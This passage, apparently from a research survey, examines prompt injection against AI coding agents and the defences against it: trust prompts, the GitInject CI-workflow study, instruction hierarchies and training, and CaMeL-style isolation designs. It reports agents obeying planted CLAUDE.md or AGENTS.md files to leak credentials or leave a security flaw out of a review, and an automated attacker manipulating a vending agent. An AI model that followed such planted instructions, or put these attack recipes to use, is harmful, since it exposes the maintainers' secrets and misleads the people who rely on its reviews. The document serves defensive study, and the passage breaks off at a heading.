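Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. Defenders of the trust prompt say something similar, but Datadog's advice means the user has to accept that the project's code may run. A developer can download a suspicious project and read it without running its Makefile. Developers who use an agent often open the project in it to find out what the project does, and by then the code may already have run. The prompt would be fairer if it included a plain warning about this. Attackers have noticed the difference, and researchers have found malicious settings in real projects.

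### Trust that outlasts the files

*Workspace trust* normally covers a folder, whose contents can change after the user has trusted it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a hypothetical open-source maintainer who trusts their own repository. Months later, a stranger sends a pull request that fixes a bug. The maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's branch, a separate version of the project, and opens Claude Code to review it. The branch includes a file that defines a tool server with a familiar name. In Immersive's test, Claude Code ran the attacker's program before the user had typed anything, even when nobody had signed in.

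Anthropic told Immersive that this was "working as designed", because trust in a folder extends to whatever the user later puts there, including other branches. It added that Microsoft's VS Code editor follows the same model. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* does disable tasks and debugging until the user trusts a folder. Immersive accepts that Claude Code behaved as Anthropic intended but objects to the design, arguing that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it.

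Immersive has the stronger argument. Maintainers open strangers' branches to inspect code they don't yet trust. Someone who approved their own code in January has not formed any opinion of a file that a stranger wrote in June. Immersive also reports that Claude Code can't be used in a folder the user declines to trust, so the maintainer had no more cautious way to use it there.

It is less certain how often the attack would work. Anthropic writes in its security documentation that tool servers defined in a project have a separate approval prompt, which some kinds of session skip. Immersive saw no such prompt, possibly because of the version of Claude Code or the kind of session it used.

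### GitInject

Immersive's attack works only if a maintainer opens the branch, but in a CI workflow the agent opens it automatically. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test what happens in that case. For each test, their software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack, waits for the agent to finish, checks what changed and deletes the repository. They used components that projects rely on. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Claude Code's action, 2,200 that mentioned Codex's and 1,600 that mentioned Gemini CLI's.

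The study tested eleven attack scenarios in live workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of the 23 combinations of scenario and workflow, 15 succeeded. Every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity. In Cline's case, a request in an issue led the agent to reveal the names of private repositories. For the other three, the most serious attacks came through instruction files.

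In these scenarios, an attacker with no rights in the project opens a pull request that adds a file called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. The workflow downloads the project with the pull request's changes applied. When the agent starts, its harness finds the new file and loads it as the project's own guidance. The agent therefore receives instructions from the unmerged pull request it is about to review.

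One version of the attack stole credentials by having the agent include them in its review comment. Another got the agent to leave a security flaw out of its review. The pull request added a security module that compared secret values in a way that lets an attacker guess them by measuring response times. Its CLAUDE.md contained an instruction not to comment on comparisons in security code, with the explanation that a separate team handled those. Claude caught the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude followed the instruction and reported only unrelated problems.

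To separate the file's effect from the wording's, the researchers also put the same instructions in the pull request's description. With three Gemini models, an instruction to reveal Google's API key worked every time from GEMINI.md and never from the description. Ten reworded versions of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 all worked from CLAUDE.md, and none worked from the description. Both kinds of instruction-file attack worked on seven of the nine models tested, while six of the nine resisted every attempt to steal secrets or sway a review through a pull request or issue.

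The two models that resisted the instruction files were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest tested from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed both. So a model can sometimes recognise a bad instruction even when its harness presents the file as trustworthy. The evidence is thin, because the study tried only two such attacks on each model, five times each. Five failures in a row are still compatible with an attack that succeeds 43% of the time.

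Two of the Claude attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, which host code in a similar way. On Hugging Face, however, token theft worked from the description too. The researchers suspect that their agent on that site gave both texts equal authority, but they didn't check.

The results for Google's workflow call for some caution because the researchers changed its trigger. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request, but the new trigger provides them. Google documents this option with a warning. The theft of the Gemini key depends on that change, but the attack on the agent's judgement does not, since it needs no secrets.

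GitInject also examined how far other tests of agent security can be trusted. It took 69 cases already run on GitHub, where 14 attacks had succeeded, and repeated them in three simulators that imitate an agent's tools. AgentDojo, a widely known simulator from 2024, missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. A simulated shell has no access token stored in a file, so an agent that obeys the attacker finds no token and the simulator records a failed attack. AgentDojo also counted as successful 8 attacks that GitHub's real restrictions had stopped. The two simulators that detected nothing had higher overall accuracy than AgentDojo because most of the attacks had failed on GitHub.

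Six of the ten tasks behind these percentages relied on things that exist only on a real workflow machine, which the simulators' designers never meant to model, so the percentages don't measure how simulators perform in general. Still, a defence's good score in a simulator is weak evidence that it will work in a CI workflow.

### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences on nine attacks that arrive by pull request and on five ordinary review tasks. In one test, they removed files written in Markdown, the text format that instruction files and most documentation use.

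| Countermeasure | Ordinary reviews completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | |
| Don't leave the job's token on disk | 5 | 6 | Other keys stay exposed |
| Limit the agent's commands | 4 | 5 | Some reviews need a shell |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 | Changes to documentation go unreviewed |
| Start the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | Outsiders get no automated review |
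| Stop the agent from merging changes | 4 | 9 | Its reviews can still mislead |
| Token, command and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 | One attack on judgement and one on cost remain |
| Those three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | Both of the costs above |

Every project should keep the token off the disk, which takes one line in the workflow and broke none of the legitimate tasks. Limiting which commands the agent can run is also sensible, but it can't stop an attack on the agent's judgement, which succeeds if the agent leaves something out of a review. Most of the measures also failed to stop the attack that runs up the project owner's costs by filling a pull request's description to GitHub's limit and asking for a very long answer. Each attempt cost the owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7.

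The author filter stopped all nine attacks, but this is weak evidence of its quality because all nine came from people outside the trusted list, and the filter simply stops those people from using the agent. Removing Markdown files is less drastic, but it doesn't cover other ways to configure an agent. Gemini CLI also loads commands from files in another format, and Claude's action accepts tools written as code. The researchers didn't test those routes, and each new version of an agent may add more.

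### Three ways to improve on a single yes

The most promising fix is to load settings only from the accepted branch, the version of the project that maintainers have already approved. Anthropic did this for part of its GitHub action after the flaw described in NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*. The action used to start any tool server defined in an unmerged pull request, which let an outsider run code in the same environment as the workflow's secrets. Since version 1.0.74, it restores the tool-server file and Claude's settings folder from the accepted branch before Claude starts.

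This has little downside. A pull request that legitimately changes the settings is reviewed under the old ones, as a careful maintainer would want. Finding every file that matters is harder. In April 2026 an outside contributor, mahangu (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's restore step covered the CLAUDE.md in a project's top folder but not those in subfolders. Claude loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when it reads nearby files, so an attacker could put one beside the code under review.

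For some workflows, Anthropic also suggests keeping the accepted branch as the agent's working folder and placing the pull request in a subfolder, added as an additional directory. By default, Claude Code doesn't load a CLAUDE.md from an additional directory, but it normally does load one from a subfolder of the working folder. Because the pull request is in a folder of both kinds, anyone adopting this layout should test which rule applies.

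Restoring files protects a project from changes proposed by outsiders. It doesn't help when the maintainers have accepted a rules file without seeing its hidden text, or when someone downloads a project whose owner is the attacker.

Immersive proposes asking the user again when a file changes. The harness would store a fingerprint of every executable setting when the user trusts the folder and compare the files with those fingerprints at each launch. In the maintainer's case, it would have reported that the tool-server file had changed and asked for a new decision. Codex already does this for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has skipped any new or altered hook until the user reviews it. Datadog notes that the fingerprint covers the hook's definition but not the script it runs, so an attacker can change the script without triggering a new review.

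Immersive concedes that some users would click through the new prompts. The interruption seems worthwhile for executable settings, which change rarely. Instruction files are a harder case because Anthropic encourages people to keep adding to them. A team that follows this advice might see a warning every few days, nearly always about a colleague's harmless edit, and would soon stop reading the warnings. The harness could show fewer of them by asking only about changes that aren't yet on the accepted branch.

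A harness can also ask the user about each setting separately. "Run this program at every start?" is more concrete than "do you trust this folder?" and easier to answer. Codex's review of hooks works this way, as does the approval prompt for tool servers that Anthropic describes. But because Codex guarded hooks so well, Datadog's researchers looked for another route and found one in tool servers. They also argue that a list of dangerous environment variables can never be complete, because any program can give a variable a new meaning.

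Some settings can be handled without asking the user. Claude Code ignores project settings that switch off permission checks, but users can switch the checks off in their own settings. Harness makers could apply the same rule to any setting that weakens a safeguard, if there is no good reason for it to come from someone else's repository.

### Consent when nobody is present

Workflows run with no user present, so harness makers at first skipped the question of trust. An older version of Anthropic's security documentation notes that trust verification is off when Claude Code runs non-interactively. Gemini CLI went further and automatically trusted whatever folder it ran in. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates this flaw, together with a related one, at 10 out of 10 for severity. A pull request could include environment variables that made the workflow run the attacker's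 code.

Google's fix, released in April 2026, requires somebody to trust the folder explicitly, which in a workflow means its author has to add a setting. Google says projects that review only trusted people's changes can add it straight away, while projects that accept strangers' changes should harden the workflow first. This is better than automatic trust because a maintainer now has to make a decision. But they make it once, in advance, for every future pull request, so the process they approve is safe only if the hardening is good.

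Waizman's test of Codex shows that it can matter whether a user is there to approve commands. Codex has a non-interactive mode for automation, which runs commands without asking. Waizman put a line in AGENTS.md telling Codex to copy the user's cloud credentials to a temporary file before every task, then asked Codex to say hello. Codex copied the credentials and said hello. In interactive mode, the user would have seen a request to copy credentials in reply to a greeting, and would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem. Non-interactive mode blocks network access by default, so an attacker would have needed another way to collect the file. Codex now refuses this particular instruction.

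GitHub lets a project require a maintainer to approve each workflow run for an outside contributor. Anthropic recommends this setting in the README for its *claude-code-security-review* action. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the setting prevents all the attacks they studied, but only when the maintainer withholds approval. The maintainer therefore has to know what to look for. A glance at the list of changed files would reveal a new CLAUDE.md, but not that a script that an existing hook runs has been poisoned. Requiring approval also removes some of the benefit for projects that installed the agent so that maintainers wouldn't have to read every pull request.

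Merging a change is a more meaningful form of consent. When maintainers merge a settings file into the main branch, they approve a particular text, on a known date, under their own names, and the workflow can then load exactly that version every night. This works only if they review the file as carefully as code and check it for invisible characters.

A developer who runs an agent on a stranger's repository can't rely on that consent, because the people who accepted the files may be the attackers. Datadog recommends opening such a project in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, even if the developer has skimmed the files and seen nothing wrong.

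## The view that the model should learn to rank its sources

A trust prompt controls whether a file may enter the agent's context, but it can't evaluate the individual requests in the file. Software that looks only at origin can't either. It would have to treat the two requests in the invented bug report alike because the same stranger wrote both. The requests differ in meaning, and the model is the only part of the agent that interprets meaning. People who hold this view conclude that the model has to learn whose requests count, and on which matters.

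### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. It centres on a ranking of instructions called the chain of command.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | OpenAI |
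| User | The person using it | The developer and OpenAI |
| Guideline | Default habits in the Spec | Anyone above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own messages, quoted text, attached files, images | |

The model should first collect every candidate instruction, meaning those in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like a mistake. A sentence in a GitHub issue that the agent fetched with a tool is not a candidate unless someone with authority has delegated authority to it.

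The model's own messages have no authority either, so a stranger's demand shouldn't gain any when the model repeats it in a summary of a long session.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants models to rank their sources. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. With a ranking, OpenAI sets a few hard limits and leaves the rest to developers and users.

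OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category, whereas the old text mentioned it only as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal.

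According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the rule about controlling side effects has also moved from root level to user level. Users can therefore explicitly waive it. A stranger's issue still can't waive the rule because it has no authority, but a poisoned instruction file might, in principle, if the harness delivers the file as a user message.

### When a document may give orders

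Developers want agents to follow AGENTS.md, so OpenAI lets users delegate authority to documents. OpenAI treats a user who asks for a new feature as having implicitly authorised the instructions in AGENTS and README files and in relevant code comments.

The model then has to judge each instruction it finds. OpenAI wants it to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently in its final answer.

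Delegation can also be partial. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer pastes in a customer's communication preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include a request to end every reply with a line of thanks and a demand to grant any shipping discount. The model should add the thanks and refuse the discount. In another example, a user sends the model to a company wiki for new security procedures, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. Although the user delegated authority to that page, the model should stop and check, because an IT department is unlikely to have intended that instruction.

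Under these rules, the agent handling the invented bug report would run the project's script and ignore the token request. The case is harder if the stranger attaches their own script. The agent ought to ask a maintainer, but a triage agent that starts at night has nobody to ask. Making a best guess and flagging it prominently does little good if the agent has already run the script. It should leave the script alone and report that the bug is unconfirmed.

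A weaker part of the scheme is the evidence it gives the model to judge by. OpenAI suggests that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and that a random web page deserves no trust. This is right as a guess about ordinary projects, but the GitInject attacks worked by adding an instruction file to a pull request, and NVIDIA's malicious library wrote a new AGENTS.md exactly where a trustworthy one would be. A file's name and path don't show who wrote the current version, so the model can only check whether an instruction is odd, and a competent attacker will try to write one that looks normal.

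Developers can help by marking the untrusted text they paste into a prompt. OpenAI strongly advises them to put it in a special block or, where that isn't available, in a structured format such as JSON. The workflows that insert an issue's title straight into the prompt leave it unmarked. The model should still try to work out where the untrusted text begins and treat it as quoted, but OpenAI concedes that telling it apart from the developer's own instructions can be extremely difficult.

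### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets nearly the same rule. Claude gives weight to instructions from three kinds of *principal*: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but the fact that the email contains them may help it work out what the user wants. Claude should also use some judgement about how reliable a source is, and can trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website.

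thezvi describes the Spec as a set of rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character. For an agent reading a GitHub issue, the practical difference looks small. OpenAI names the kinds of file that a coding request implicitly authorises. Anthropic's general rule leaves that to the principals, and in the case of Claude Code's GitHub Action the harness settles it by telling the model to obey CLAUDE.md.

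### How a model learns the ranking

Writing the rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because no training covers every situation and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

To teach the ranking, a trainer takes an ordinary task with a known good answer, such as a user's request to summarise an issue, and inserts an instruction into the issue that contradicts the request, such as a demand for the access token. The correct answer is the summary the model would have written without the insertion. In supervised training, the model practises producing that answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a grader rewards those that complete the summary and leak nothing. The trainer repeats this across many tasks and phrasings, hoping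 the model learns the ranking rather than a list of suspicious phrases.

If every example contained a conflict, the model could score well by ignoring everything ranked below the user's message. So the trainer also needs examples where the lower-ranked text is compatible with the task and following it earns the reward.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out this recipe in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). For the compatible examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the conversation, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For the conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo became much better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. It also resisted jailbreaks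 better, although the training data included none, but it sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

The paper made the simplifying assumption that any instruction in a web page or tool output was illegitimate. That suits a chatbot that browses the web, but not an agent that has to follow AGENTS.md. The later Spec's provisions on delegation in effect correct this.

### Training against an automated attacker

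A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. OpenAI's more recent work replaces the collection with a model used only to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how this model sends an attack, looks at the reply, revises the attack and tries again.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defender models. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls one input, such as part of a local file, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, while the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so a defender can't win by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs. It then used the trained attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, released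 in 2026.

In a copy of an earlier public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also successfully attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

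The defenders also improved. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that imitate the target model's private reasoning. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked whether the newer model was safer merely because it refused more, and found that its ordinary abilities were unaffected.

### Marking data inside the model

Some researchers want to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model's input format, or even its internal representation, so that the model doesn't have to infer the boundary from context.

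StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary software to put the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate slots, each behind a reserved marker. The software deletes any copy of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. StruQ also trains the model on examples with an instruction planted in the data slot, where the correct response answers only the real instruction. Unlike a parameterised query, it relies on the model having learned to ignore instructions in the data. Simple injections almost always failed against StruQ, but attacks that used the model's internals to search for an effective string of characters still worked more than half the time on one of the models tested.

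StruQ's training shows the model good answers but never tells it directly what to avoid. SecAlign, by an overlapping group of authors, adds the bad answer. Each training example has an input $x$, which contains a real instruction and some data with an injected one. It also has a preferred response $y_w$, which follows the real instruction, and a rejected response $y_l$, which follows the injected one. Training minimises

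$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training. The first fraction measures how much more likely the good response has become, and the second does the same for the bad one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in these fractions.

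At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the good response twice as likely and the bad one ten times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in brackets becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 10)$, about 0.30, and the loss drops to about 0.55. The loss therefore falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The comparison with the frozen copy discourages changes that would take the model far from what it could already do. The SecAlign paper reports attack success rates below 10% for a range of injections, including some much more sophisticated than those in training.

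ASIDE (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's input layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a web page. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, which in two dimensions would turn $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The rotation preserves the relations between data words, but from the first layer onwards a word in the data is represented differently from the same word in an instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacks in the training data, models with this change separated instructions from data better and resisted injections better than the same models without it.

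These three methods need somebody to decide in advance which text is data. That's easy for a program that summarises issues. It's harder for a coding agent, whose harness has to classify AGENTS.md as either instructions or data. If the harness put a poisoned copy in the instruction slot, the model would treat it as trusted instructions, which the methods were meant to prevent.

### What the laboratories measure

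A success rate means little unless the reader knows how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from failures. The companies' figures differ on both.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded on average 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. When GPT-Red attacked Sol directly, as a user trying to override higher-priority instructions, it succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts. So Sol was roughly 75 times more likely to fail when the attack was in material it was reading, which is how a GitHub issue reaches an agent.

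GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its resistance to indirect attacks was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for Sol, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of Sol's. The security company Gray Swan also tested both models for OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions that covered coding, computer use and other tool use.

The table also shows an older comparison that included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the 2025 test used a different set of attacks, so its percentages can't be compared directly with those for Astra.

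| Model | Test | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Average per attempt | GPT-Red revises its attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Average per attempt | GPT-Red revises its attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | No, fixed set | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | No, fixed set | 8.5% |
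| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 2025 | 1, 10 and 100 | No, fixed set | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gray Swan, 2025 | 1, 10 and 100 | No, fixed set | 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% |

The number of attempts matters a great deal: Claude Opus 4.5 looks safe after one attempt and quite unsafe after a hundred. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing Sol's 3.77% would have an even chance of success after about 18 tries, and one facing Astra's 0.21% after about 330. They aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist a similar one, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve their odds. Needing 330 tries would still hinder an attacker targeting one particular project, because its maintainers would probably notice so many strange issues. It would hinder an attacker much less if any project would do, since they could open one issue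 in each of 330 repositories.

Whether attackers can adapt to the model matters at least as much. Gray Swan collected its attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody could have tuned them to Astra. The 8.5% figure is therefore more likely too low than too high for a determined attacker. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated attacks, and warns that defences which look good against fixed attacks can do far worse once the attacker adapts.

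OpenAI's internal figure comes from an attacker that revises its attacks, but the company used the same approach to train Astra. For half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI used an attacker that had not been used to produce training data. It describes no such separation for prompt injection. Astra may therefore have learned patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks along with the general rule. Independent researchers have found that models infer a passage's role partly from its style.

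Another of OpenAI's tests gives a sense of how far the training carries over. The researchers gave each model a browsing task in an environment that had no internet access but included a simulated message board, where posts urged the model to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol, which resisted 96% of ordinary indirect injections, followed the posts in 52% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use, but it suggests that Sol's resistance depended on attacks resembling those it had practised on. Astra opened the board and followed none of the instructions, which is better evidence that it has learned something general than its score against GPT-Red.

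## The view that untrusted text should be kept from the part that decides

Training can make successful attacks rare, but an attacker who can keep opening issues needs only one success. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". On this view, developers should build the agent so that the component choosing its actions never reads untrusted text, instead of waiting for a model that reliably tells data from instructions. Even a persuasive GitHub issue couldn't then redirect that component.

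### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software that passes data between them. The *privileged* model receives the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The designer assumes that this model could start acting against the user at any moment.

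Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model, which never receives the text of the email, tells the controller to show the user $VAR2.

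Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. This exception matters for GitHub because much of a triage agent's job is choosing a label from a list.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo all the protection. It also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it can't protect someone who pastes an attacker's text into it. Workflows that insert an issue's title into the prompt do this automatically.

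### How CaMeL works

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the design. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But an instruction hidden in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

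The researchers' own system, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Working only from the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python that sets out every step of the job. It must finish the program before the agent reads anything untrusted.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. To extract information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the type of answer to return, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, which the privileged model never reads.

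The interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags, so an address extracted from the meeting notes still counts as coming from the notes. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, using the word more loosely than Hardy did.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. A policy for email might allow a message only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. In Bob's case the address fails this test, so the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

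### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the core of the guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls set out in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Nothing in an issue can add a call to that program. The policies add a second guarantee by restricting which data may go into which call.

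Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, an effect known as *branch steering*. Garby and colleagues also found a weakness in the interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program sets the variable "urgent" to false and changes it to true only if an issue mentions a security flaw. If the variable stays false, its value still depends on the issue, but the interpreter may tag it as trusted. Better software could fix this. Writing and maintaining the policies is a harder problem, and Willison doubts that ordinary users could do it well.

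Several groups have run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 simulator with 97 tasks involving office work, Slack, banking and travel. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of tasks and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of tasks. The original CaMeL paper reported about 35%, and Hu, Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to giving CaMeL three attempts at each program instead of the usual ten. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports similar results from a separate run, in which none of 629 attacks worked and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

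Both groups were promoting rival designs, but their figures agree closely. The zeros are also more convincing than most simulator scores, because they follow from how CaMeL works and don't depend on a model recognising the attacks. Still, a defence that halves the number of tasks an agent completes is hard to recommend for general use.

### The bug report as a program

The invented bug report about the spreadsheet converter is a better fit for this design. From nothing but the maintainers' request to confirm and label bugs, a privileged model could write this program:

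```
issue = get_issue(number)
report = ask_quarantined_model(
    issue,
    kind=["bug", "feature request", "question"],
    script=["filenames", "formulas", "dates", "none"])

if report.kind == "bug" and report.script != "none":
    result = run_project_script(report.script)
    if result == "failed":
        add_label(number, "bug")
```

The quarantined model reads the whole issue, including the hidden comment, and fills in two fields. It sets the kind to "bug" and the relevant script to "filenames", which is one of the project's own scripts. The interpreter runs that script and, when it fails, adds the label.

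The hidden request for the access token reaches only the quarantined model, which doesn't have the token and can't post anything. That model might be tricked into answering with an instruction of its own, but the interpreter accepts only the values on the two lists. Even if the attacker gets it to choose the wrong value, no line of the program posts a comment.

If the stranger attaches a script, the program cannot run it, because the quarantined model can choose only from the project's scripts. If the privileged model had written a line that ran attachments, a policy could have blocked the call because the file came from the issue.

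The maintainers might also want the agent to post a friendly reply. The program would need a line that posts free text, and an attacker could influence that text, for instance by getting the quarantined model to recommend a malicious download under the project's name. The token would still be safe unless the program also posted something that contained it, such as a full log from the test script. A policy could block that post if the interpreter tagged the log as private.

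### Simpler designs for simpler jobs

The maintainers' request is the same for every issue, so a person could write this program once and check it carefully. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs along these lines, some much simpler than CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The last column of the table applies each design to GitHub issues.

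| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Use in issue triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a menu of ready-made actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action | Good for labelling, if every action on the menu is harmless |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls | Good for a fixed routine, risky if the plan includes shell commands |
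| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, then software or another model combines the answers | Misrepresent their own document | Good for sorting a large backlog |
| Dual model | A privileged model directs a quarantined one, as Willison proposed | Falsify the values it extracts | Good for longer jobs with well-defined fields |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values and steer between branches | Good, but more than most triage needs |
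| Context minimisation | The harness deletes a request after turning it into something narrower, such as a database query | Influence the narrower version | Useful if the agent writes a reply after choosing a label |

Fixed plans can give a false sense of security when the agent's tools are powerful. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that tidies a user's files commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Instructions in a malicious file could still cause it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive without departing from its plan.

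The best design for an agent that only labels issues is to have a model with no access token or tools read the issue and choose a label from a fixed list. A few lines of ordinary code then add the label. Aikido's attack on the Gemini CLI repository worked because the model that read the issue also had permission to edit it, which it didn't need for choosing a label.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are much less optimistic about software engineering. In the safest design they consider for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. The agent would lose the explanations and examples, which are often what a programmer needs most. The researchers conclude that developers can secure agents built for one application, but general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while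 they rely on current kinds of language models.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

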